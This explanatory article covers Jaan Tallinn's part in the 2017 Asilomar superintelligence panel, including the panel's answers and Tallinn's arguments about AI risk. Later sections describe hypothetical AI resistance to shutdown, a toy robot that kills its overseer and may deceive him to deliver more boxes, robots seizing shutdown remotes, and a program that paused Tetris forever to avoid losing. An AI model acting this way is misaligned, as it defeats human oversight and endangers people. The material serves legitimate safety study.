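# Jaan Tallinn on the 2017 Asilomar panel "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?"

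## What was the panel, and why was Tallinn on it?

"Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" was a panel discussion at Beneficial AI 2017, a conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, about the future of artificial intelligence. On the afternoon of 7 January 2017, nine people, including Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, spent about an hour discussing whether machines far more intelligent than humans are possible, whether anyone will build them and whether that would be good. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, was one of the nine. He had helped to found the institute that organised the conference and was one of its sponsors.

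### Terms

In his late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people at nearly everything, from dealing with others and showing good judgement to making scientific discoveries. A chess program therefore does not qualify, however well it plays. *Human-level AI*, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across the whole range of mental tasks.

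*Takeoff* is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days and slow if it takes years or decades. The case for a fast takeoff starts with a machine good enough at engineering to design a smarter version of itself. That version would do the same job better and faster, so each round would be shorter than the last.

The *control problem* is how to make an AI do what its makers intend when it is more capable than they are. This is hard partly because nobody can write down human values precisely, and partly because a machine built to collect reward can't collect any once it is off, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account of attending, reports that the technical people there were interested in leaving the AI uncertain about its own goal. The AI would treat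 each reward as evidence about what people value. It would also treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence, because that person may understand human values better than it does. The researchers thought this was possible, but only if they rebuilt reinforcement learning (the method of training a system by reward) from the ground up.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an *existential risk* as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be terrible, but it falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

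### The conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the meeting. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists five people behind the institute, namely Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. FLI had held its first conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, which produced an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. The signatories asked for more research, not a ban. Tallinn signed along with the other two founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the centre's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) records. FLI then began a programme of research grants.

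Asilomar was the follow-up conference. It began with a two-day workshop on 4 and 5 January, where the grant recipients could present their work, and the main conference ran from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for 2017, puts attendance at 146, including economists, lawyers and company heads as well as AI researchers. According to the New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), geneticists had met in the same small town, Pacific Grove, in 1975 to discuss whether their work would end up harming the world.

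Superintelligence took up only part of the programme (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). Friday was mostly about economics and automation, and Sunday morning was about law, policy and ethics. Saturday's sessions covered human-level AI in the morning and what might come after it in the afternoon. Slate Star Codex interpreted this order as deliberate, because researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployment and weapons, then stay for the afternoon on superintelligence since they were already there. The subject was still somewhat embarrassing. One well-received talk included a story about a postdoc who hid his AI safety research from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

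### The Asilomar AI Principles

The conference is best known for a list of 23 principles for AI research and policy. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted the list from existing reports on AI and revised it after surveying the attendees. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, sometimes producing several rival versions of one principle, and the staff then polled everybody. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of the participants.

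Most of the list deals with matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five principles, under the heading "Longer-term Issues" in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), are the ones that bear on the panel:

- Capability Caution (19): since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
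- Importance (20): advanced AI could be a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and deserves care and resources to match.
- Risks (21): planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact.
- Recursive Self-Improvement (22): AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to very rapid growth need strict safety and control measures.
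- Common Good (23): people should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not a single country or organisation.

None of these commits a signatory to the view that superintelligence is coming, or even that it is possible. Principle 19 only rules out confidence that it is impossible, which probably helps to explain how sceptics could sign. Two signatories drew opposite lessons from the principle, in comments that the Future of Life Institute collected. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the wording but disliked that, as he read it, it hinted that superhuman AI was close. He thought this distracted from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued from computer security, where the custom is to plan for the worst case. He held that we should assume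 AI will become as capable as it can, because nothing is lost if the assumption turns out wrong. That is true only if preparing takes little away from other work, and Weld's complaint was that it took attention from problems that needed it.

Tegmark, writing in the annual report as FLI's president, said the Principles had "real teeth" because they name recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk, whereas the 2015 letter had referred vaguely to keeping AI beneficial. But the text doesn't say who would check a developer's safety measures or what should happen if they fell short. Slate Star Codex called most of the Principles "generic platitudes" and doubted that the agreement at the conference was as deep as it looked. Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, think the large number of wealthy and powerful signatories is a reason to examine the list critically. Still,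 more than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January 2017, and Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, reports that California unanimously adopted legislation in support of the Principles on 30 August 2018.

Tallinn's signature on the Principles is harder to document than his signature on the 2015 letter. The institute he co-founded drafted the Principles, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) credits the centre's researchers and advisers with helping to develop and agree them. Neither organisation's account of the drafting names him as a signatory. He is unlikely to have objected to the list as a whole, but with 90 per cent support, about fourteen of the 146 people could have disagreed with any single principle, so the Principles are weak evidence of his own views.

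### The afternoon of 7 January

The superintelligence session ran from three o'clock to six. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Bostrom and Tallinn were scheduled to give talks before the panel, and Tallinn's talk helps explain the reasoning behind his panel answers. The programme listed two questions for the panel: "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" and "What would we like to happen?" Both take human-level AI as given. The morning's programme had covered whether, when and how it would happen, with talks by Hassabis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both joined the afternoon panel.

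A second panel, without Tallinn, then discussed technical research and what people could do immediately to improve the chances of a good outcome. It included Legg, Krakovna, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Tegmark moderated the first panel, as the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) notes. The people on stage were these:

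| Name | Post in January 2017 | Other part in the conference or in FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Spoke before the panel; scientific adviser to FLI |
| David Chalmers | Philosopher, New York University | None in the programme |
| Sam Harris | Author and podcast host | None in the programme |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind | Spoke that morning |
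| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author, at Google | Spoke that morning |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Sponsor; scientific adviser to FLI |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist, Berkeley | Organising committee; spoke on the opening day |
| Bart Selman | Computer scientist, Cornell | Organising committee; workshop speaker |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of FLI and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Sponsor; spoke before the panel; workshop moderator |
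| Max Tegmark (moderator) | Physicist, MIT; president of FLI | Organising committee; gave the welcome |

Five of the nine panellists had helped to plan the conference, fund it or advise the institute behind it, which affects how much weight to give any agreement among them. Slate Star Codex reported that many prestigious researchers at Asilomar were publicly sceptical of superintelligence, but the panel did not represent that wider group. Most of the panellists had already decided that the subject deserved serious work, whatever they thought about when superintelligence might arrive or how dangerous it might be.

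### Tallinn's roles

Tallinn was closer to the organisers than anyone else on the panel. According to his biography at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, he was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing program Kazaa. He later invested in young companies, including DeepMind, which his fellow panellist Hassabis ran. Tallinn was also a director of DeepMind for a time.

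He had also worked on existential risk. He founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, then FLI with Tegmark and the others, and he gave money to other organisations in the field. All three CSER founders gave talks or appeared on panels at Asilomar, according to CSER's report. Of the five conference sponsors Conn thanks, Tallinn and Musk were the two who also sat on the superintelligence panel.

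Two days earlier, at the workshop, Tallinn had moderated a discussion on prediction with Allan Dafoe of Yale, FLI's Anthony Aguirre and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project. The workshop also had its own panel on whether takeoff would be fast, slow or not happen at all. So when Tegmark asked the panel about timescales, Tallinn had recently spent part of an afternoon on forecasting.

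The organisers probably wanted Tallinn on stage for his practical experience. Russell and Selman could speak as AI researchers, and Bostrom and Chalmers as philosophers. Tallinn was neither, but he had written software that a great many people used, had sat on the board of a leading AI company and was funding research into how AI might go wrong. He had publicly backed AI safety research for at least two years, so his answers are best read as those of a committed participant.

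### The recording

The Asilomar conference policy discouraged attendees from reporting who had said what, so that speakers would not worry about how their words might look later. Slate Star Codex gave only general impressions for that reason. FLI posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, under what Conn calls the conference's "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement. The schedule links to a video and slides for Tallinn's talk and for Bostrom's, but to neither for Legg's. The panel video is therefore the main evidence of what each panelist answered.

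The video of the panel came out within a month. Harris's own page for the discussion, *Superintelligence* (2017), is dated 30 January 2017, and FLI put the panel first among the conference videos in its newsletter of 2 February. By the end of the year the video had more than 300,000 views. Musk was a large part of the attraction. When Pepping (2017), in *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE*, recommended the video on 3 February, the headline named only him and called the rest "other great minds". Pepping also lists the parts of the discussion. It opens with about three minutes of quick questions, to be answered yes, no or "it's complicated", then moves to timescales, how to slow things down, risks and what might reduce them, and finally the upsides.

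## What did Tallinn answer, and how did the others differ?

Tallinn answered "yes" to both of Tegmark's opening questions, whether superintelligence is possible and whether it will actually happen. The fullest written account of this round is Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think...*, an article for marketers that reports the answers for the panel as a whole and doesn't quote Tallinn. All nine panelists thought superintelligence possible. All said without hesitation that it would happen, except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was clearly joking.

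Tegmark also asked whether the panellists would like superintelligence to happen. The press reports don't include anyone's answer, so Tallinn's has no written source. His answer should be in the video, among the quick opening questions.

| Tegmark's question | Tallinn | The other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence possible? | Yes | Yes from all eight |
| Will it happen? | Yes | Yes from six, "probably" from Bostrom, a joke from Musk |
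| Would you like it to happen? | No written record | No written record |
| How long would takeoff last? | No report names him; probably years | Days (Musk), "it depends" in substance (Hassabis), mostly years from the rest |

The reports don't quote any longer remark by Tallinn either, so his documented part in the panel consists of two one-word answers, and the more detailed remarks all come from other people. He may have said more, since the reports also quote nothing from Russell, and each writer was choosing from about an hour of talk with particular readers in mind. Big Think, a website about ideas, gave most of its space to Musk. Rufo Guerreschi's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, a blog post by a campaigner for international governance of AI, includes a rough transcription of the passages on that subject.

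### Why the three questions are separate

Whether superintelligence is possible is a question about physics and engineering. Marketing AI Institute lists three assumptions behind a "yes": that human intelligence is an engineering problem and not a philosophical one, that processing power has no physical limit, and that a machine past some threshold could quickly make itself smarter. A "yes" doesn't require the last two. Processing power may well have a physical limit, but superintelligence would still be possible if that limit were far enough above the human brain. Self-improvement affects how fast superintelligence would arrive, not whether it can exist, so someone could think it possible and still expect it to take human engineers another century of ordinary work.

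Even if superintelligence is possible, it might never be built because nobody pays for it, governments forbid it, or civilisation collapses first. Harris answered "yes" when asked whether it will happen, but added that a catastrophe or some other world-changing event could still prevent it. Musk said much the same later, when he was being serious. In Guerreschi's transcription, he says we are heading either for superintelligence or for the destruction of civilisation. Bostrom's "probably" leaves more room for doubt than either answer, and the reports don't include his reasons.

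We can't tell from either answer whether superintelligence would be good. People can expect a recession without wanting one. At the conference, Chalmers raised the possibility of a future world dominated by AI and without consciousness, according to Big Think's page on Tallinn. People could build unconscious machines that do exactly what their makers intended, and the result would still be terrible if conscious experience is what makes a world worth having.

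A panellist who answered "yes", "yes" and then "it's complicated" would think that people will build superintelligence unless something stops them, and that whether to welcome it depends on conditions such as who builds it, how carefully, or what goals it has. It would then make sense to work on those conditions. But the panellist need not believe in a particular date, a fast takeoff or a high probability of disaster. Someone who expects a wonderful future with a small risk could say "it's complicated", and so could someone who would halt the research tomorrow if that were feasible. Even if Tallinn gave this answer, it would reveal little about how worried he was.

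### How long takeoff would last

Tegmark next asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The reports don't quite agree on how the panel divided:

- 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), a technology blog's write-up, describes a consensus of years, with the exception of Musk, who in the blog's opinion was playing to the crowd.
- Nature World News (2017) has Musk at days and others at several years, with nobody above 100 years.
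- Marketing AI Institute has several panellists at a number of years and "others" at a matter of days, but the only person it quotes in favour of days is Musk.

Tallinn therefore probably said "years", or something close to it. But none of the three names him, and a blogger might describe a "consensus" even if one or two people had answered differently.

Musk's estimate was more qualified than it sounds. He said that once an AI is as smart as "the smartest most inventive human", it "could be only a matter of days" before it is smarter than all of humanity put together. He started from the best human inventor, well above ordinary human ability, and gave no figure for how long an AI would take to get from the ordinary level to that one. Someone who expected that step to take three years could accept everything Musk said and still answer "years" to Tegmark's question. But Musk's end point was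 also higher than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires only a machine much smarter than the best individual brains.

For comparison, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to Bostrom's book on the subject, summarises surveys in which AI researchers gave a 10 per cent probability to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and 75 per cent within 30 years. Most of their probability fell between two and 30 years, so an answer of "years" was fairly ordinary. A takeoff of days was a minority view, but the researchers had not ruled it out.

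According to Nature World News, Hassabis gave no number and said the answer would depend on the architecture (the basic design) of the first system to reach human level. This seems right. A system that could get smarter by rewriting its own software might improve very quickly, while one that needed new chips and data centres for each improvement would have to wait for people to build them. Nobody knew in 2017 which kind would come first, which is a reason to distrust confident answers in either direction.

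Selman questioned whether there would be a single moment to measure from. He expected AI to pass human level in a number of areas, "but not in all at the same time", and called this "an uneven process". Suppose a machine is far better than any human at mathematics, programming and chess but can't yet manage ordinary social judgement. It doesn't yet meet the definition of human-level AI. When it acquires the missing skill, it will already be superhuman at most other things, so the measured takeoff will be very short even if its progress was gradual throughout. This may explain some of the apparent disagreement between "days" and "years".

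Kurzweil added that people might not notice when AI reached human level. As Big Think quotes him, people dismiss every advance, from chess to self-driving cars, as not really AI. He expected the same with AGI, which would have "been around for a few years" by the time the controversy settled. If he and Musk were both right, superintelligence could arrive while experts were still arguing about whether AI had reached human level.

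### "Days to years" was not a forecast of the arrival date

Several reports confuse the length of takeoff with the time until superintelligence arrives. Big Think says that for most of the panel it was just a matter of when, and then that the predictions "ranged from days to years". Guerreschi writes that everyone agreed superintelligence may be just years or a decade away. Nature World News puts Musk's days next to a remark by Bostrom that superintelligence may come in the next few decades, as if both were answers to one question. (It also credits the video to Bostrom's institute in Oxford instead of FLI, so it isn't a very careful source.)

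Musk estimated how long superintelligence would take to follow if human-level AI were reached, but he didn't say in his answer when human-level AI would arrive. A longer takeoff doesn't imply that superintelligence will arrive later. Somebody who expects human-level AI in 50 years and a takeoff of one week expects superintelligence later than somebody who expects human-level AI in five years and a takeoff of 30 years.

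Russell is a counterexample to the claim that everybody on stage thought superintelligence was close. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI association when they expected it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* quotes Russell's answer as "more than 25 years". That answer is consistent with his "yes" at Asilomar a few months later.

The distinction matters because the years before human-level AI are time to prepare, while takeoff is the time left to notice and correct mistakes once the machines are already very capable. Tegmark told the panel that the timescale makes a huge difference. Hassabis agreed, saying that if events move faster than society can respond, it becomes very hard to predict whether the outcome will be good.

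Harris argued that a distant arrival date should reassure people less than it does. People tend to relax when they hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, but this only makes sense if you know how long it takes to build it safely, and nobody does. He called the comfort an "illusion that the time horizon matters". The argument is good against complacency, but the phrase goes too far, because a hundred years is still better than ten if the work takes thirty. There is also a case for delaying some of the work, since researchers who start very early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine.

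### Slowing down, regulation and access

Most of the panel's practical disagreement was about who should have the technology and who could slow it down. Bostrom didn't think anybody could do much about the overall speed of AI research, because the forces pushing it are too large. He proposed making sure that whoever reaches superintelligence first has a big enough lead to go slowly for a few months during the transition. He would have liked the whole takeoff to be slow, but the advantage of getting there first made it hard for him to see how it could be. The only slow scenario he could see, according to Guerreschi's transcription, had a single contender who "can then stop and think".

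A lead of this kind helps only if the leader uses it. If Musk is right that the transition would take days, the leader would have to pause before reaching the threshold, because there would be hardly any time to decide afterwards.

Hassabis relied more on agreement among developers than on one of them having a lead. He suggested that the most capable developers might agree on safety procedures, or agree to verify their systems before going further, even if that took three years. He called coordination a core problem to tackle immediately. Developers in a race are tempted to cut safety work because it doesn't make a system more capable and may hold it back a bit. He expected coordination to be especially hard between national governments. He also believed people had given too little thought to how many AIs there should be and who would set their goals.

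The same worry came up elsewhere at the conference. Slate Star Codex recounts that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the winner gains an enormous advantage, both will probably skip safety testing. The lead Bostrom discussed doesn't help here, because neither team has one. An agreement between the teams might help, if each can check that the other is keeping to it.

Musk's main fear was that if only a small group had the power of advanced AI, they would become dictators with "dominion over Earth", as a second Big Think report quotes him. He wanted a fast direct connection between brain and computer, because people already use phones as extensions of themselves but can only get information out of their heads slowly. He also wanted what he called the democratisation of AI, with the technology available to anyone who wants it. He thought the result would probably be more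 egalitarian than the present.

Musk's good future requires that no group be far ahead of everybody else, which is close to the opposite of Bostrom's slow transition, where few groups, ideally one, can be near the frontier. Each approach addresses a real danger but worsens the other, because nobody is in a position to pause if everyone has the technology, and everyone else has to trust the group that has it if only one does. An audience member pressed Musk on this. Guerreschi garbles his name, but he was evidently Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist on the organising committee. He asked whether AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, and what mechanisms could spread the gains if so.

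Musk did accept that access would need some limits. He called regulators "a bit of a buzz kill", but pointed out that they already oversee aircraft, cars, drugs and food. He said AI posed the same kind of public risk and expected it to be regulated too. The comparison with aircraft suggests one way to partly reconcile his view with Bostrom's, since anyone can buy a plane ticket but very few companies can get permission to sell an airliner. It works less well for software that people can copy and run at home.

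Kurzweil thought that even complete technical success wouldn't be enough, and that part of the work had to be political. He asked the audience to imagine that researchers had built the safest and most beneficial AI possible, but that the political system had become totalitarian. According to 33rd Square, he also argued that human-level AI is by definition human, so making AI ethical is the same problem as making people ethical. This argument is weak because matching people's abilities doesn't give a machine their motives. It also doesn't apply to machines beyond human level, which were the subject of the panel.

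Harris also pointed out that more intelligence might cure diseases such as cancer, and that humanity already suffers from not having enough of it. This is one reason somebody could be seriously worried about superintelligence and still want it.

### How much the agreement is worth

Nine people agreeing that superintelligence is possible looks impressive until you remember how close most of them were to the organiser.

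Etzioni's survey gives some idea of what a less selected group would have said. Of the 80 people who replied, 7.5 per cent expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said "never". If a quarter of experts say "never", the chance that nine picked at random would all expect superintelligence is only about one in thirteen. The survey may also be skewed, since 59 per cent of the people Etzioni asked didn't answer. Still, it suggests that the panel nearly all agreed superintelligence will happen largely because of how the panellists were chosen. Most of the survey's respondents also expected superintelligence eventually, so the panel wasn't on the fringe.

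Etzioni was at Asilomar. Conn lists him on the morning panel about human-level AI, but he wasn't on the superintelligence panel that afternoon.

Some people at the conference may not have said what they thought. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, observed that the conference did a great job of making it common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI alignment (getting an AI's goals to match human ones), "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". When prestigious people call for the research on stage and the room applauds, a doubter in the audience may conclude that everyone else is convinced, and keep quiet. Alexander's remark was about the value of alignment research, not the panel's answers, so it isn't evidence that any panellist was insincere.

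The panellists answered the quick questions aloud in front of their colleagues, so similar pressure could have affected their answers, though probably not much. They could answer "it's complicated" instead of yes or no, and Bostrom said "probably" when nearly everyone else said "yes". A few minutes later, the panel gave different answers about takeoff in front of the same audience.

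## What arguments lay behind his answers?

Conn's programme lists no title for the talk that Tallinn gave before the panel, only the questions for the whole session: what is likely to happen if somebody develops human-level AI, and what people can do now to make a good outcome more likely. Tallinn had already answered both in an essay, an interview and two talks in 2015 and 2016. He argued that a powerful AI could be disastrous without being hostile, that a good outcome isn't the default, and that researchers should therefore work on control before such machines exist. He may have arranged the argument differently at Asilomar, but he is unlikely to have changed his mind in eight months.

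### From Skype to AI risk

Tallinn came to the subject because of a legal dispute in 2009 between the founders of Skype and the private equity companies that had bought most of the company from eBay. He ended up on the opposite side from Skype, which made his daily work there difficult. In 2015 he told Edge, a website of essays and interviews with scientists, that he had started looking for other important things to do and came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher in California. He was impressed by the argument that powerful AI will turn out well only if people work to make it so.

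Tallinn met Yudkowsky, began giving money, and then introduced the organisations in the field to one another. He chose existential risk over inequality or global warming because he didn't think he could make a significant difference to either. Few people took existential risk seriously, so a well-known engineer could help just by lending the arguments his reputation. He described taking the arguments in, repackaging them in his own words and giving talks about them. His agreement with the other panellists at Asilomar is therefore not fully independent evidence, because he was partly passing on a case made by other people, including Russell, whom he cited in the same interview.

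He told the story again at SciFoo 2015, an informal conference of about 200 people at Google in California. Tallinn, Bostrom, Tegmark, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan each spoke for five minutes about the future of AI. HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015) reports only the personal history from Tallinn's talk. One answer in the discussion afterwards was that you have to be a consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results) and ask why you are involved in "a project that randomizes the world". This sounds like Tallinn, who called himself "a convinced consequentialist" in the Edge interview, but the article credits the answer to the panel as a whole, and Bostrom could just as easily have given it.

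### Competence without malice

In the Edge interview, Tallinn started from the fact that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, not their speed or their hands. Gorillas now live in a world run by a smarter species, and he didn't want humans to put themselves in the same position by accident. Following Russell, he said the worry was that AIs would become more and more competent, not that they would be angry at people. The better a system is at steering the world towards something people don't quite want, the more dangerous it is.

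Engineers can normally fix this sort of mistake by building a first version, seeing what is wrong with it and building a better one. Tallinn argued that this stops working once a system can model what its makers are doing. The system would then work out that there is an off switch and have *instrumental* reasons (reasons that serve its other goals) to disable it. He said people could start on *corrigibility* research, which tries to design systems that let people correct them or turn them off.

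He also argued that technology looks good to us because the market rewards developers whose products fit what people value. That feedback is missing when an army develops the technology, and he thought it would become unreliable anyway as technology grew more powerful. This seems right for a catastrophe that leaves no customers to punish the company responsible. It is less convincing for smaller failures, which customers notice and which may give plenty of warning.

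Tallinn considered AI a special case because it can develop further technologies, with people or perhaps without them. He called it a "meta-technology" in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015), a short essay for Edge's annual question. In an earlier lecture at the University of Sydney, advertised in Concrete Playground's *Intelligence Stairway*, he argued that technological development would at some point no longer need human input. This would help explain a "yes" to whether superintelligence will happen, because progress would no longer depend on how clever human researchers are.

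Tallinn came closest to giving a date when he told Edge that philosophers have had thousands of years to explore the philosophical side of the problem, but people now need answers within "a decade or two", in the form of computer code. That is a deadline for research and not quite a forecast, but it suggests he did not expect human-level AI to take until 2100. He gave no probability of disaster in either Edge piece, and in the interview he said he had become "much more calm" after getting to know people at AI companies, whom he considered well-meaning.

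### The precedent of the atomic bomb

Tallinn's favourite example of what to do was LA-602, a report in which Manhattan Project scientists examined whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and destroy the Earth. He considered it the first piece of existential risk research and wanted more like it. He wrote that the scientists prepared it six months before the first nuclear test. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the test, but physicists had been working on the question since 1942.

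Even critics of the AI argument accept that the physicists were right to check. The Idle Words talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, given in Zagreb in October 2016, begins with the same episode and calls the physicists' worry "a legitimate concern". Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy. The physicists needed to know whether each fusion would set off enough others to keep the reaction going.

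The physicists could calculate this because they knew a good deal about nitrogen. Nobody in 2015 had equivalent knowledge of a superintelligent machine, because nobody knew how one would work. LA-602 is therefore a good argument for attempting a safety analysis, but it doesn't show that a reliable one was possible. Tallinn admitted that a technology able to invent other technologies makes the analysis harder. His recommendations were correspondingly modest: agree on a research agenda, do the research and take precautions. He told Edge that it was too early to know what social institutions would be needed.

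### The robot and the boxes

Simple models are one way to study a machine that doesn't exist yet if intuition about it is unreliable. Tallinn took this approach in *Toy Models of Superintelligence Control Problem*, a lecture in Tartu whose recording is dated 17 May 2016. He said that people, including AI developers, try to imagine a human-level AI and end up giving it human psychology such as "evil intent". He proposed looking at small models with several agents, each simply pursuing its own goal, because these already show many of the problems that worried the experts.

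Tallinn presented one such model at a Machine Learning Meetup in January 2016. Sats (2017) gives its rules in *Visualization of the AI Control Problem*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Tartu. A "human" and a "robot" share a grid with some boxes and a delivery zone.

- The human can't move, but can switch the robot off at any time.
- The robot can push boxes around. If it enters the human's square, the human is eliminated.
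- The human gets 100 points for the first box delivered and nothing for the rest.
- The robot gets 100 points for every box delivered.
- Both lose a point for every move made.

The human wants one box delivered quickly and the robot switched off straight afterwards. The robot wants to deliver all of them. To see what follows, suppose there are three boxes, each takes 10 moves to deliver, and going over to the human's square first adds 5 moves. (These distances are only an illustration.)

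| What the robot does | Robot's points | Human's points |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers one box, then the human switches it off | 100 − 10 = 90 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Eliminates the human, then delivers three boxes | 300 − 35 = 265 | 100 − 35 = 65 |

The robot does almost three times as well by eliminating the human, because the human would otherwise prevent the delivery of boxes two and three. Its reward includes no term for the human or for staying on.

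The result doesn't depend much on the distances. The two extra boxes add 90 points each after subtracting the points lost in moving them, so the detour raises the robot's score as long as it takes fewer than 180 moves. The opposite corners of a 10-by-10 grid, the size Sats used, are only 18 moves apart. With a single box, the robot would gain nothing from the detour and would leave the human alone.

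The robot's behaviour depends on its ability as well as its goal. Suppose the human might notice the robot and switch it off at the end of the detour, leaving it with minus 5 points. Eliminating the human still gives a higher average score if the chance of this is below about 65 per cent. A clumsy robot that would always be caught would therefore behave perfectly and deliver one box. Someone who watched it might conclude that it was safe, and then be badly surprised by a more capable version with the same goal.

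Taking away 1,000 points for eliminating the human works in the table, but the robot still gains from not being switched off. It therefore has a reason to look for another way to stay on, such as keeping the human from seeing the first delivery. The software at Tartu could limit what each agent sees, and Sats noted that this allows agents to learn deceitful strategies. The designer would have to anticipate every such trick.

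Tallinn commissioned a neuroscience laboratory at Tartu to train real neural networks on this task, and Sats built the project's web page. In the laboratory's version, the human always switched the robot off after the first box. By May 2017, four months after Asilomar, the network had learned to rate situations more highly as the robot got closer to a box, or closer to the delivery zone when it was carrying one. Its ratings also rose sharply when the human was eliminated. This result was preliminary. The network was unfinished and had no memory, and Sats said the robot was not yet behaving particularly intelligently.

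### Can a toy model show anything about real AI?

The obvious objection is that the person who wrote the rules also decided the result. The human sits still, the robot can kill by walking into a square, and the two rewards conflict from the start. In the Tartu version, the robot had no other way to deliver more than one box. Real systems in 2016 were also nothing like the robot in the table, which knows the whole situation and calculates the best plan. Marcus made a related point at SciFoo, where he said that deep learning was easily fooled and that nobody knew how to give a machine common sense. Image recognition programs, for example, mistook wavy patterns for starfish. He expected general AI to take at least 20 to 40 years.

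Part of the reply is that Tallinn's claim was limited. Many people thought an AI would have to be malicious to be dangerous, and a single clear counterexample refutes that, even if it is artificial. But one invented case can't show how common the problem is, so it doesn't establish that real AI will probably behave like the robot.

The blog post *Toy model convergent instrumental goals* tries to close this gap. It builds on an earlier version of the box model that Tallinn had improved, and asks whether robots with different goals would do the same things. The model now has two humans, one with a remote control that turns robots off and one with a remote that changes their goals. Any robot that runs over a human gets that human's remote. A robot that wants exactly what the humans want, which is one box, would still kill them if it thought they might switch it off too early. A robot whose only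 goal is to keep the humans safe would kill one of them if that human seemed likely to endanger both.

The post calls all this "very situational" but argues that the effect is generally stronger in richer environments. If there are several kinds of robot, and humans sometimes press the wrong button, nearly every robot wants the remotes, whatever its goal. This is plausible, but it comes from reasoning about the robots rather than running them, and the post acknowledges that negotiation between several agents is hard to model. A richer environment also offers more ways to get a box delivered without killing anybody, such as asking for permission or making a deal.

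Benson-Tilsen and Soares offered a more general, mathematical reply, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). They modelled an agent whose actions use up resources and may produce new ones. They argued that, under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents tend to seize all available resources, so mere indifference to people is enough for conflict. They said that the theorems were not difficult and that the model was "not intended to be surprising". Unlike the boxes example, the model reaches a conclusion that doesn't depend on one layout of the grid. But it still assumes a rational agent, which a critic like Marcus would question.

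MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of a talk, defends that assumption by arguing that as developers remove an agent's mistakes, it will act more and more as if it had consistent goals and beliefs, however it works inside. If so, the toy robot, though a poor model of the AI of 2016, is a better model of what Tallinn was worried about. People who accepted the argument didn't expect the learning systems of the time to behave this way, so the absence of such behaviour was weak evidence against it, but this also made the argument very hard to test.

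A working program did support one part of the argument. Sats cites software that learned to play old Nintendo games and avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game for ever. It did what its score rewarded instead of what its programmer had in mind, with no malice and very little intelligence. It posed no danger to anyone and didn't resist being turned off.

Other critics accepted that machines could become very capable but doubted the conclusion. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, spoke at Asilomar on the morning of the panel. Jack Clark quotes him as saying in mid-2016 that people smart enough to build superhuman machines would probably not be stupid enough to give them "infinite power to destroy humanity". The box model suggests that infinite power isn't necessary, because the robot eliminates the human using only the ability to move around, which it needs for its job. But LeCun's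 point still has some force, since a wall around the human would save him, even though the robot would have the same incentive to get extra boxes. Whether people can build a similar barrier for a real system depends on how much access the system needs to be useful, and on whether it can find a way around the barrier that its builders missed.

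## Has Tallinn held to his 2017 answers?

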